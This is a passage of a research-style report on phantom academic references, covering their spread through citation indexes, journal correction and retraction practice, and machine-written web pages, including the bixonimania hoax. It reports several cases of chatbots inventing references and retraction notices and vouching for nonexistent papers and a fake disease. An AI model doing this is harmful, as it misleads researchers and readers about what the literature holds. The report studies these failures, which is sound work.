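Nearly 90% of the papers credited with citing the phantom reference were conference papers, and almost two thirds of those were in Procedia, a series published by Elsevier. The phantom was a sample reference at the end of a conference template. Authors were supposed to type over it, and a few hundred apparently forgot, which is less than 0.5% of the roughly 85,000 Procedia papers. Among twelve of the most-cited papers credited with citing it, eight used it to support a statement on an unrelated subject. Three listed it as a reference but never cited it in the text, and one was included only because of an indexing error and did not contain it at all. The count had passed 500 by November 2019, according to an update that Harzing lists in *18 pages tagged "academic referencing"*.

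*GhostCite* reports a more recent case, in which sixteen papers at three AI conferences cite a real 2020 paper, *AugMix*, under a wrong title. Google Scholar shows 220 citations of that version. *GhostCite* suggests that authors may be copying the error from each other, but it also reports that the "cite" button on OpenReview, a site that hosts conference papers and reviews, gives the same wrong title. That could explain the repetition without any copying between papers.

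A chatbot could also be a shared source. If a model tends to give the same invented reference to similar questions, as Claude did with the name Elena Vasquez, authors who have never read each other's work could all cite the same nonexistent publication. Simkin and Roychowdhury's method would count most of those citations as copies, because it treats every repeated error as evidence of copying.

### The education paper with 43 citations

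Tay first looked into these problems after seeing a post on the social network Bluesky about a nonexistent education paper with 43 citations in Google Scholar. The paper is attributed to Williamson and Piattoeva, real researchers who have published on related subjects, including in 2019 and 2020. Some of the papers that cite it are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so a chatbot probably did not create the reference by combining the researchers' names with a plausible title. Earlier language models were available, but Tay thinks they are an unlikely source. Someone may instead have misremembered a title or merged two real works into one.

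The dates are weak evidence, though. The citing papers come from very poor sources, and Tay admits that their dates may be wrong but later writes that the 2019 citations "prove" Google Scholar's weakness is older than generative AI. The Van der Geer reference is much better evidence of this, because Harzing and Kroonenberg documented its 398 citations in 2017.

Even if a person invented the education paper, chatbots may have helped to spread it. Tay suggests four ways in which it could have reached 43 citations:

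- People found the citation-only entry and cited it.
- People copied the reference from papers that already had it.
- Chatbots found it on web pages and passed it on.
- Chatbots invented similar references, which loose matching added to the same entry.

Nobody has worked out how many citations each of these contributed. In the model, the first three increase m and the fourth increases k. The first two don't require AI, only careless authors and an index that lists works it has never found. But AI can add new phantoms much faster than people can, as the rise since 2024 suggests.

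### How a chatbot confirms a phantom

The free version of ChatGPT told Tay that this paper was real. A web search for a title finds pages that contain its words, and when the paper doesn't exist, these are mainly papers that cite it. Such a page shows only that somebody cited the work, though it may look like good evidence because it is on a journal's site and gives the title, authors and year. To establish that the work exists, the chatbot would need to find the article itself or check the contents of the journal issue where it should be.

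The paid version, which reasons longer before answering, sometimes did better. It found the Bluesky post and reported that the paper was fake, but its conclusion changed with the wording of the question. Its successes also depended on someone having already exposed the phantom publicly, which nobody has done for most phantoms. Tay tried only this one reference, so the test shows that the failure can happen but not how often.

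Google Scholar blocks most automated visitors, so chatbots usually cannot read its citation-only entries directly. They can still get the same details from other sites. Tay mentions academic social networks, reference managers and library search systems that display information from Google Scholar. Some journal platforms also turn each reference into a link to the reader's library. Even if the cited work does not exist, the link can open what looks like an ordinary catalog record, with an option to request a copy from another library.

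When a chatbot confirms that a nonexistent work is real, an author may trust the answer and cite the work. The next search can then find one more page that mentions it, which makes another false confirmation easier. Tay compares this to "citogenesis", the web comic XKCD's term for an error in Wikipedia getting into a published source, which Wikipedia then cites as proof.

### Chains that nobody has traced at scale

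Zhao and colleagues expect phantoms to spread because authors and automated tools build on earlier reference lists, but they did not measure how often this happens. No large study yet follows individual phantoms from one paper to the next. *GhostCite* comes closest, tracing one clear path in which a paper at a leading conference cited a work with wrong details and later papers copied the error. As with *AugMix*, this was a faulty reference, not a clear case of an invented work.

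The *GhostCite* data suggest that papers at the eight conferences it covers rarely repeat the same invalid citation. *GhostCite* found more than 700 invalid citations in 56,381 papers, but only nine of the invalid titles appeared in three or more papers. This may understate the repetition, because a nonexistent work could have many more citations outside those conferences. Most of the papers also date from before the sharp rise in invalid citations in 2025, so there has been little time for anyone to copy the newest ones.

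To trace a chain, researchers would need to sort the citing papers by date and check whether each later paper also cites an earlier one that contains the phantom reference. If both papers share an unusual mistake, such as an impossible page range, copying is more likely. They would then have to rule out a shared source, which is harder now that the source may be a private chatbot conversation.

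## Retraction and correction after publication

Once a paper with a phantom reference is published, only the journal can change the official version. Journals designed their correction and retraction procedures for faulty data, plagiarism and honest mistakes, long before chatbots existed. They fit phantom references awkwardly because the false item is usually one line in the reference list, not the paper itself.

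### How a notice reaches readers

A correction changes part of a paper that readers can otherwise rely on. An expression of concern warns readers of doubts that the journal has not yet resolved, and a retraction withdraws the whole paper. Each journal decides which to use, with advice from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), a membership body for journals and publishers. COPE recommends retraction when there is clear evidence that the findings are unreliable, whether because of misconduct or honest error, and correction when only a small part of a sound paper is wrong. It says in its guidelines that retraction is meant to correct the literature, not to punish authors.

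A notice normally has its own DOI. The publisher registers it with Crossref, in a record that also gives the DOI of the paper concerned. In 2023 Crossref acquired the Retraction Watch Database and made it free to use. The database also includes retractions that publishers never registered, and Retraction Watch says it has more than 65,000 entries. Indexes such as OpenAlex use this data, as do reference managers such as Zotero and EndNote, which show a warning next to any retracted paper in a user's library.

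This system relies heavily on identifiers, so it can warn people about a paper that contains a phantom reference but not about the phantom itself, which has no DOI and no publisher to withdraw it. If an author had copied the false *Nature* reference from the dental paper before the journal corrected it, the author's reference manager would show no warning, because the correction is attached to the dental paper. Topaz's team has proposed that research-integrity databases record fabricated references as a separate category, according to CIDRAP. That could help if it included a searchable list of confirmed phantoms.

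Notices also fail to reach copies outside the publisher's control. A downloaded PDF stays as it was, and although many PDFs have a button that opens the paper's current status, the reader has to click it. A preprint may contain the same phantom reference as the journal version and sit on a server that the journal doesn't run. Text collections often drop the page banner and the links that would lead to a notice. The website of the University of Hong Kong's social work department hosted its own PDF of Bai, Yip and colleagues (2025), *Forty years of fertility transition in Hong Kong*, which its journal later retracted over AI-invented references. Someone at the university would have to mark or remove that file.

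Some editors directly contact researchers affected by fabricated citations. On March 31, 2026, the editor in chief of *Disability Studies Quarterly* emailed professor Sarah Richardson about a hallucinated citation involving Richardson's work. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) presents this as unusual. Direct contact reaches the people most likely to care, but it does not alert others who have already copied the reference.

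### How often journals act

Retraction Watch reports that publishers had taken no action on over 98% of the 2,810 papers in which Topaz's team found fabricated references. The team checked in February 2026, using the Retraction Watch Database and other sources. Topaz told ThePrint the figure was 98.4%, which means about 45 papers had received a correction, retraction or other notice.

In many cases, probably nobody had complained to the publisher, because the phantoms were unknown before the audit, so the 98% figure is not a rate of rejected complaints. Many of the papers were also very new. Retraction Watch's *Publisher to issue corrections to papers with fake references* includes PubPeer's own statistics on 20,784 papers that had comments on the site before a journal retracted them. The median time from the first comment to the retraction was 10 months. At that pace, most papers from late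 2025 would still have had no notice in February 2026, even if a reader had complained on the day they appeared.

Journals often leave reported papers uncorrected, however. *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing* cites a 2023 study of more than 17,000 publications reported on PubPeer, of which journals had corrected only 21.5%. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* followed 243 papers on a type of brain hemorrhage. By July 30, 2025, journals had acted on a third of them, correcting 55, issuing expressions of concern for seven and retracting 19, mostly because of the researchers' reports. If phantom references followed the same pattern, reporting all 2,810 papers would still leave most of them unchanged. Journals might correct more of these papers, since it is easier to confirm that a reference doesn't exist than that someone has manipulated an image.

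### Three complaints and their outcomes

*China Population and Development Studies* published the Hong Kong fertility paper on October 17, 2025, and retracted it 59 days later, on December 15. The Star's *Journal defends work with fake AI citations amid Hong Kong university probe* (2025) reported on November 11 that at least 20 of the paper's 61 references seemed not to exist. The journal at first stood by the work. On November 14 its publisher, Springer Nature, added a note that it was investigating, according to The Standard's *HKU PhD students paper under investigation over suspected AI generated references*. Two days after the retraction, the university announced that its inquiry had confirmed the invented references, and RTHK (2025) reports that the corresponding author, Paul Yip, stepped down as associate dean. Yip had also asked for the retraction, 李 and 梅 write. In the retraction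 notice, the journal admitted that its editorial office had overlooked checking the references, according to VnExpress' *Top-11 global university professor resigns after AI-generated fake citations found*.

Faults in the *DARU* article that criticized PubPeer came to light almost at once. The journal published it on November 13, 2025, and six days later added an editor's note saying that it would take action after further investigation. The editor in chief, Mohammad Abdollahi, who is also the article's last author, told Retraction Watch that he had been "really blind to the submission process" and that two coauthors had used ChatGPT to check the references for mistakes. Springer Nature, which publishes the journal for its owner, Tehran University of Medical Sciences, said that this arrangement complicated the case. Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn't updated article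 with fake reference* (November 4, 2026) reported that the journal still had not updated the article.

In May 2026 the two editors of the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* and their deputy published an editorial there about attacks on academic freedom. Several of the articles it cited do not exist. The publisher, Taylor & Francis, was investigating by September 8, when Retraction Watch published *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references* (2026). The publisher asked the authors for details that would verify the references, and it retracted the editorial on November 12 because their answers did not resolve the concerns, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal's editors for fake references* (2026).

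These cases ended very differently, and the number of false references doesn't explain why. In Hong Kong, a university was investigating and the corresponding author wanted the paper withdrawn. At the education journal, the publisher handled a complaint about the journal's own editors. At *DARU*, the investigation concerned a paper by the person who runs the journal, which the publisher did not own.

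### Whether one false reference should be enough

Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of *JAMA* and *JAMA Pediatrics*, want journals to retract any paper with a hallucinated reference. In a commentary published with the *Lancet* letter, they argue that authors are responsible for everything in a paper and that retractions might make others check their references. David Resnik, who studies research integrity at the US National Institutes of Health, told Retraction Watch that the decision should depend on how much the citation supports the study's results. Topaz agrees. He would retract a paper whose conclusions depend on invented references, but thinks correction "may be more proportionate" when one or two are incidental. Correction could be enough for many of the papers in the audit, since 91% had only one or two.

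Journals currently follow neither rule consistently:

| Paper | References that do not exist | What the journal did |
|---|---|---|
| *International Dental Journal*, ChatGPT carbon calculator | 1 | Corrected it about two months after the complaint |
| *DARU*, criticism of PubPeer | 5 of 17 | Added an editor's note, with no update a year later |
| *Biology of Sport*, ages of soccer players | 16 | Plans to correct it |
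| *China Population and Development Studies*, fertility in Hong Kong | At least 20 of 61 | Retracted it |
| *PNAS*, commentary on the aging brain | Most of a dozen or more | Retracted it |

The strict rule is simple, editors could not bend it for colleagues, and a phantom reference shows that nobody checked the entry. But even Cabanac, who told Naddaf and Quill that a paper with hallucinated citations is "like a plane flying with inexistent bolts", would have the journal issue an expression of concern first and then choose between correction and retraction.

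The strict rule would overwhelm journals. Naddaf and Quill roughly estimate that more than 110,000 publications from 2025 are affected, which is more than all the retractions in the Retraction Watch Database. According to *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing*, journals issued more than 10,000 retractions in 2023, about twice as many as in 2020. Editors would also have to check each case by hand, because about 9% of the references that Topaz's team called fabricated were probably real.

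The rule would also change what a retraction means. Readers now take a retraction as a warning not to rely on the findings. If a sound clinical trial had one corrupted reference in its introduction, retracting it would signal to doctors that they should ignore good evidence. Bauchner and Rivara's deterrence argument is also hard to reconcile with COPE's view that retraction is not a punishment.

Judging each reference by its role is fairer to authors but easier to abuse. Jessica Waite, a hospital librarian in England, found that 12 of the 14 references in a paper on the psychological effects of bowel surgery did not exist. The paper had appeared in *Digestive Diseases and Sciences*, another Springer Nature journal. Its only author told Retraction Watch that she had submitted the wrong draft and supplied a new list of 21 sources, but the reporters could verify only four. A third list had 25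 sources, which all seemed to be real. She said the article's content and claims were unchanged. If a journal accepts such a list as a correction, readers will see real references beside claims that may never have come from them.

The person who decides which references matter may have a stake in the answer. Piotr Zmijewski, the editor in chief of *Biology of Sport*, coauthored the soccer paper in the table and a second paper with two nonexistent references. A commenter on PubPeer wrote that the unverifiable references concerned "substantial portions" of the two papers. Zmijewski denied using AI and said he would correct the references.

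The *PNAS* commentary is harder to classify. Its authors might have been able to restore the intended references from the PubMed IDs they had given Copilot, which would favor a correction. But a commentary has no data of its own and relies on other people's work for nearly everything it says. According to 李 and 梅, the authors also used AI to generate a figure, which the journal's rules forbid, so the retraction was not only about references.

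Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini, the research ethicist who called the *Lancet* analysis simplistic, argued in March 2026 that nonexistent works in a review or a study of citations amount to fabricated data if they directly support the conclusions. They consider this research misconduct. Renee Hoch, who heads publication ethics at the publisher PLOS, says that misconduct requires intent and that universities should decide whether it occurred. A journal can retract an unreliable review without deciding whether there was misconduct.

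Chris Graf, Springer Nature's director of research integrity, describes a more practical test. The publisher corrects a paper if the authors can document how the false references got in, such as through a translation tool, and can show that the rest is reliable. Taylor & Francis applied a similar test to the editorial on academic freedom. This test depends less on editors' opinions about which references matter, and it would expose authors who find sources only after someone complains. Combined with Hosseini's demand for a public correction even when the findings are unaffected, it seems better than either retracting every paper with false references or leaving the decision to editors. A paper would be retracted if its authors could not show what they had read.

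The likelihood of a penalty probably deters authors more than its severity does. Journals have acted on fewer than 2% of affected papers, so authors have little reason to care whether the penalty would be a correction or a retraction.

Other researchers sometimes prompt a journal to act. The *Journal of Medical Ethics* retracted the high school student's paper in May 2026 and another article with AI-generated references in July. Leiter (2026), in *Journal of Medical Ethics retracts article with fake AI-generated references*, credits an article in the journal *Bioethics* with exposing the second article.

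### Citations after retraction

Authors often go on citing retracted papers, usually without mentioning the retraction. The *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted a widely read COVID-19 study in 2020. *Research misconduct and medical journals (2025)* cites an analysis that verified 652 citations of the study, 355 of them made more than three months after the retraction. Only 115 of the 652 mentioned the retraction, so at least 240 of the 355 later citations did not. In ear, nose and throat research, 98.2% of citations made after a retraction did not acknowledge it, according to a study listed in Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2025).

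*Retractions of publications on central nervous system tumors* found that 462 of 515 retracted papers (90%) were still cited after retraction, and that 182 had more citations after retraction than before. The second figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because a paper retracted within months of publication has had little time to collect citations, so later ones can easily outnumber them. To show how much retraction reduces citations, researchers would need to compare each retracted paper with a similar unretracted one.

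Retraction does somewhat reduce the reward for being cited. Since 2025, Clarivate has excluded citations to and from retracted papers when calculating the impact factor, the best-known measure of journal prestige. But this doesn't inform a reader who never sees the retraction notice. The figures also concern papers with serious faults of their own. A paper retracted over its references poses a different danger, because someone may copy a phantom reference from it without citing the paper.

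### Whether language models know about retractions

A language model may learn from a paper without connecting it to its retraction. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) tested this with 161 articles that journals had retracted before October 2023. They came from a list of the retracted or questionable articles that had attracted the most attention on social media and in the news, so the models' training data was unusually likely to include discussion of the retractions. Thelwall ran three models offline, all with training data extending to mid-2024 or later. He gave each model an article's title and abstract and asked it to say whether a journal had retracted the article, explain why and copy out the notice.

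| Model | Retracted articles it recognized (of 161) |
|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B (OpenAI) | 29 (18%) |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | 25 (16%) |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 19 (12%) |

All three models correctly recognized the same 14 articles. If each had picked its articles independently, they would have agreed by chance on about 0.5 of an article on average. The models had evidently learned something about a few famous retractions from their training data, but their detailed explanations were usually wrong, giving the wrong journal or an invented reason.

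For comparison, Thelwall gave the models 34,070 articles from eight journals run by the publisher MDPI, almost none of which had been retracted. When given the full text, the models wrongly reported a retraction 55 times and correctly denied one 48,977 times, an error rate of 0.11%. In almost half of all cases they gave no usable answer. Some of the 55 false reports came with complete retraction notices, which the models had invented much as they invent references. One notice named the wrong journal, listed papers that the article had supposedly copied and cited COPE's guidelines.

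Three of the MDPI articles turned out to be retracted, each with "RETRACTED:" at the start of its title. The models reported this correctly in eight of nine answers based on the full text. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that a warning inside the text works much better than one the model has to recall from training. Journals often add this word to the title when they retract a paper, but copies made before the retraction lack it.

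The wording of the question may have made the models look worse than they are. They were instructed to answer from the title and abstract, and many replied that the text provided showed no sign of a retraction, which suggests they relied on the abstract instead of recalling anything about the article. A question that named the article and asked for any information about it might have produced more correct answers.

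The models also could not have told from a paper's faults that a journal should retract it. When Thelwall asked whether the MDPI articles contained clear methodological errors, the models answered yes for 58% to nearly 100% of the articles, depending on the model and the journal. In a small sample that Thelwall checked, most of the reported errors were minor, doubtful or wrong.

All three models are from 2025, and a current chatbot that searches the web can find a retraction notice if it looks for one. Thelwall's results apply when a model answers from memory. Memory is likely to help even less with papers that contain phantom references, because few of their retractions attract nearly as much attention as these 161.

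### Replacing a report without a notice

Government reports usually have no DOI or journal editor, and a department can replace a faulty file on its website at any time. Two reports from 2025 show how much readers can lose when this happens.

On May 22, 2025, the White House released the "Make America Healthy Again" commission's first report, on chronic disease in children. A week later the news site NOTUS reported that seven of the cited studies did not exist. The report credited a paper on teenage anxiety to an epidemiologist who told NOTUS she had not written it. The White House blamed "formatting issues" and replaced the report with a version without the seven references. To find out what had changed, readers had to rely on journalists or compare the new version with a saved copy of the old one.

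In July 2025, Australia's employment department published a report that Deloitte's Australian firm had written for it on an automated system that penalizes people on welfare. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed references to works that did not exist and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. In early October the department posted a new version, which stated that it replaced the earlier one and corrected its references. It also disclosed that Deloitte had used an OpenAI model. The firm agreed to repay part of its fee and said that the findings and recommendations had not changed. Rudge pointed out that the new version sometimes replaced one invented source with several real ones, which suggested that the original claims had not come from any particular source.

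Anyone who opened the Australian replacement could therefore learn that an earlier version had contained errors. But neither government had a system like the one journals use to link a notice to the original paper, so someone who had saved or cited the first version would receive no warning.

Journals sometimes make silent changes too. In one of the 243 animal studies with image problems, the journal replaced an image without saying so and added a notice only months later, after the researchers complained. Silent replacement gives new readers a cleaner text, but anyone who quotes the old version then appears to have forged or misquoted it. A public notice with the date, the false reference and its replacement lets people with an old copy see what was wrong with it. It also gives search engines and chatbots a page that identifies the reference as false.

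## False pages on the web and the chatbots that repeat them

Courts and journals can attach a notice to a false document, but most web pages have no judge or editor to do this. Anyone can publish a page, and a chatbot that searches the web may soon draw on it. Language models have also made pages very easy to produce, so it matters how many pages they have written and whether those pages are less accurate than what people write.

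### How much of the web is machine-written

The best current estimate is that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, compared with almost none before 2022. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) made this estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They ran AI-text detectors, programs that estimate whether a language model wrote a passage, on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl and corrected for the detectors' errors. The share of pages with such text has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

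The team also ranked sites by PageRank, which scores a site by how many other sites link to it and how important those sites are.

| Group of pages | Share with AI-generated or AI-edited text, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Most central sites | 11.6% |
| Least central sites | 27.5% |
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com addresses | 29.5% |
| .edu addresses | 6.1% |
| .gov addresses | 5.8% |

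The most central group has only about 900 sites, such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive. The least central sites belong mostly to small businesses, local organizations and individuals. Most of the growth has come from the edges of the web, where few people would notice a false page but a search engine can still find it.

The overall level is less certain than the trend. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) used one of the same detectors on 490,000 English pages from Common Crawl, without correcting for the detector's errors. None of the groups of pages it plotted reached 10% at the start of 2026. The growth rate that Visokay's team found implies about 26% for English-only pages at that time. The two teams may distinguish AI-edited from human text differently, which could explain part of the gap.

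The share is higher among new sites. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) estimates from a sample of Wayback Machine pages that 35% of websites published around mid-2025 were AI-generated or AI-assisted. Common Crawl also contains many old pages, which lower its average.

### Whether machine-written pages are less accurate

These figures don't measure falsehood. A shop can use a model to tidy up an accurate description of its products, and people wrote false pages long before chatbots existed. *DeGenTWeb* (2026), a study of websites dominated by machine-written text, cites a tally of 1,254 "unreliable AI-generated news" sites, but the tally doesn't show what share of machine-written pages are false.

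Dolezal's team came closest to measuring whether AI text is making the web less accurate. A language model picked out up to five checkable claims from each sampled page, and 50 people recruited online looked for evidence for or against them. If AI text were reducing accuracy, months with more of it should have had a higher share of refuted claims. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.19) and not statistically significant (p = 0.27). Most American adults in the team's survey, however, believed they were running into more false information as AI text spread.

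The test was too small to rule out a real decline. Each checker handled five articles, so together they covered at most 250, or about eight for each of the 33 months. The test also compared articles by month rather than comparing AI pages with human ones. A claim counted as an error only if a checker found evidence against it. Nobody has written about an invented study, so there is usually no evidence against it, and a careful checker would choose "not enough evidence", which did not count as an error.

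Machine-written pages can even be more accurate than the pages they compete with. For *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) collected ten Google results for each of 1,000 questions with known answers. They had a small OpenAI model, GPT-5-nano, combine several results into new articles, as a content farm might to attract search traffic. A larger model judged 67% of the new articles correct, compared with 52% of the original pages. But GPT-5-nano had real pages to draw on, and a model writing from memory would probably do worse.

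### A disease that does not exist

The best-documented case of a false page reaching chatbots is a hoax. In early 2024 a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, invented bixonimania, a condition that supposedly causes sore, discolored eyelids after too much blue light from screens. She wanted to show her students how information gets from the web into a language model, she explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*.

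| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 16, 2024 | The first blog post about bixonimania appears on Medium |
| April 13, 2024 | Chatbots describe the disease as real |
| April 26 and May 6, 2024 | Two preprints appear on Preprints.org |
| November 27, 2024 | The journal *Cureus* publishes a paper that cites one of them |
| March 30, 2026 | *Cureus* retracts the paper |
| April 7, 2026 | *Nature* reports on the experiment |
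| April 10, 2026 | Preprints.org withdraws the preprints |

The team made the preprints look credible at a glance by naming researchers and a university, but anyone who read them should have seen the joke. The ending "-mania" is used in psychiatry, not for eye or skin diseases. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates roughly as "lying loser", and neither his university nor its city exists. The text mentions funding from the Galactic Triad and thanks colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, at least one preprint states that the entire paper is made up. The abstract of the second preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), gives the wavelength of its "blue light" as 500–700 nanometers, which is mostly green to red.

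In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive blue light, according to Smithsonian magazine. Some of the chatbots' answers came from questions that named the disease. When Osmanovic Thunström described only symptoms, the chatbots first suggested more common causes such as conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania after she ruled those out and mentioned screens and blue-light glasses.

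The *Cureus* paper shows how a hoax can get into ordinary research. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024), in *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, studied 250 people with dark circles around the eyes at a hospital in India. They found that patients with more severe dark circles had more screen time. In discussing this finding, they described bixonimania as "an emerging form" of the condition linked to blue light and cited one of the preprints. That sentence didn't affect their measurements, but it gave readers a false explanation for the link with screen time.

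Osmanovic Thunström believes the paper made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real, because a peer-reviewed journal now mentioned it. That is plausible, but confirming it would require comparing chatbot answers from before and after November 2024.

The hoax later led to another false claim, when a viral thread in May 2026 said that ChatGPT had diagnosed 40 million people with bixonimania. The newsletter aicentral traced the number to OpenAI's estimate of how many health-related questions of any kind ChatGPT receives each day.

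### Why the first answers probably came from search

Judging by the dates, the first answers probably came from retrieval, although Osmanovic Thunström presents the experiment mainly as a lesson about training data. The answers of April 13 came only 28 days after the first blog post. For a model to have learned about the disease in training, a crawler would have had to copy the post, and a developer would have had to filter the crawl, train a model on it, test the model and release it, which normally takes many months. A search engine only has to index the page, and Copilot could search the web through Microsoft's Bing. The preprints can't explain these answers, because the first preprint appeared 13 days after them.

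The chatbots might also have made up their answers because users asked about the disease as if it were real. A model could invent everything in Copilot's answer in reply to such a question. This explanation works less well for Gemini's mention of blue light, since nothing in the word "bixonimania" suggests it, unless the question mentioned it.

In 2026 some chatbots still suggested bixonimania to people who described matching symptoms, while several began to give correct answers after *Nature*'s report. Models released in 2025 or 2026 may have trained on crawls that included the preprints, the *Cureus* paper or both, so later answers could have come from either training data or web search. To tell which, someone would need to ask the same model with web search on and off.

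Bixonimania was also unusually easy to spread. Almost nobody else had used the word, so a search for it in April 2024 would have found little except what the team had planted. Researchers call this lack of other results a data void. A false claim about diabetes would have to compete with thousands of accurate pages, but a search for the title of most phantom references would find little else, as with bixonimania.

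### How a chatbot's answer becomes a new page

A false claim on an ordinary web page can be repeated in much the same way that a phantom reference gains citations. A chatbot finds the page and summarizes it, and someone publishes the summary on a blog or in an article, perhaps without a link to the original. Once a search engine has indexed the summary, the next search returns two pages that agree, and a person or chatbot may count them as independent sources.

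The *Cureus* paper may have been part of this loop. According to aicentral, Osmanovic Thunström thinks researchers cited the preprints because they used AI tools to compile references without checking them. If so, an AI tool found the hoax, a journal published a paper citing it, and other chatbots could then cite the journal. But no public evidence shows how Banchhor and colleagues found the preprint.

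AI search tools cite machine-written pages. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked four chatbots with web search 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. The chatbots cited 26,266 different pages, and the team could extract text from 19,154 of them. A detector classed about 16% of these as AI-generated. Copilot had the highest share, at 27.8%, followed by Gemini (14.7%), Perplexity (9.4%) and ChatGPT (7.3%).

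The true shares are probably higher. The team tested the detector on 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-generated. If AI wrote all of them, the detector missed about 31%. The total used to calculate ChatGPT's share also seems to include pages that the team couldn't read, which would make the share look lower.

Visokay's team estimated that around a fifth to a quarter of English-only pages contained AI text at about the time of the audit, so these results don't show that chatbots prefer machine-written pages. Most of the AI-generated sources in the audit were on obscure sites. The 25 most-cited sites received 24% of all citations but accounted for 3% of the AI-generated sources.

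Some retrieval programs do favor machine-written text when they have a choice. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, gave 13 programs a mixture of human passages and machine-written versions with the same meaning. They scored the top five results of each search as

Δ = (H − M)/(H + M)

where H is the total weight of the human passages, M is that of the machine-written ones, and the passage in position i has weight 1/log₂(1 + i). A score of 1 means that people wrote all five passages, and −1 means that a machine did.

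Five of the programs had learned mainly from questions paired with passages that people had marked as relevant. Their average scores were negative in all 14 test collections, though not always statistically significant. Scores for the other eight programs were mixed. When the team trained three of those eight on marked passages, the three shifted toward machine-written text. Contriever's score on one collection fell from 0.280 to 0.012, about the change that would result from replacing a human-written passage in fifth place with a machine-written one in every search.

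The team's explanation is that passages people mark as relevant tend to be written in smoother, more predictable language. Machine-written text is also smooth and predictable, so a program that learns to reward those qualities will favor it too. The programs' scores correlated only weakly with unpredictability (between −0.02 and −0.03), so predictability can't be the whole explanation. Older programs that match keywords have no consistent preference, according to *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025). Commercial search engines keep their ranking methods private, so it is unclear how far these findings apply to them.

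Yu and colleagues tested what happens as machine-written pages accumulate. They started with the ten Google results for each question and added up to 20 synthetic pages, one at a time, so that two thirds of the pages were synthetic by the end. In one version, the new pages were the articles that GPT-5-nano had compiled from the search results. In the other, a model had written articles without using those results and then replaced facts in them with plausible errors.

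| Pages added | Ranking method | Synthetic share of top ten | Synthetic share of cited pages | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Keywords | 0% | 0% | 68% |
| Compiled from real pages | Keywords | 81% | 87% | 68% |
| Compiled from real pages | Language model | 80% | 82% | 70% |
| Deliberately false | Keywords | 19% | 0.5% | 66% |
| Deliberately false | Language model | 0.1% | 0% | 68% |

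The compiled pages came to dominate the results without making the answers worse, so a company that monitored only accuracy wouldn't notice. But the results lost independent sources, because all 20 new pages drew on the same ten originals. An error in one original could reappear in several new pages and look well supported.

The false pages did much less damage, because the model that wrote the answers almost never cited them. But they had been written without the real search results and competed with ten real pages for every question. A page about a nonexistent disease or paper faces far less competition. The experiment also covered only one round of the feedback loop, since no synthetic page drew on an earlier one.

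### Wikipedia's deletion rules

Wikipedia was the most-cited site in Allaham and Diakopoulos's audit, so a false article there could reach many chatbot answers. Its volunteer editors normally discuss a proposed deletion for seven days. According to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles*, they agreed in August 2025 that an administrator can delete an AI-generated article without this discussion if it shows clear signs that nobody reviewed it.

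Under Wikipedia's speedy deletion policy for AI-generated articles, one sign is text that a chatbot addressed to its user, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on", and the other is fabricated citations. According to Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles*, these include nonexistent papers and real sources on unrelated subjects, such as beetle research cited in a computer science article. Administrators can check for these signs without an AI-text detector, which might wrongly accuse a human writer. But the policy doesn't cover an article if its author has removed the chatbot's remarks and cited real papers that are on the right subject but don't support the text.

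For less obvious cases, Wikipedia's page on presumptive removal of AI-generated content describes how editors can restore removed text. They may have to check that the cited sources are reliable and support the text, and rewrite the text where necessary. It makes sense to give them this work, because a chatbot can produce an article in seconds and volunteers could never keep up if they had to disprove every sentence before removing it.

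There seem to be no published figures on how many articles administrators have deleted under the new rule, or on how long those articles had been online. Without them, nobody can tell how much false text the rule keeps from readers and chatbots. Wikipedia's problem was growing before the rule existed. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff, 2024) used two detectors to estimate the minimum share of AI-generated text in new articles, and found a marked increase since the release of GPT-3.5.

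### What deletion leaves behind

Preprints.org handled the bixonimania preprints much as a journal handles a retracted paper. Its page for the second, by Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024), still shows the title and the invented authors, but it now has "Withdrawn" before the title and a notice that the content is fabricated. This is more useful than an empty page because a reader who follows a citation there learns that the study is fake.

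Some copies lack the notice. At least one search index has kept a version of that page with the original abstract and no sign of the withdrawal. The Wayback Machine has a copy of the first preprint from January 2026, three months before the server withdrew it. The second preprint carried a license that lets anyone copy and redistribute it. A text-only copy of the *Cureus* paper on a US government server does not mention the retraction at the top and still includes the sentence about bixonimania.

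Wikipedia articles have the same problem, because other sites copy them. One personal website, for example, hosts a March 2026 copy of Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence in Wikimedia projects*. If editors removed an error from that article, the copy would still contain it.

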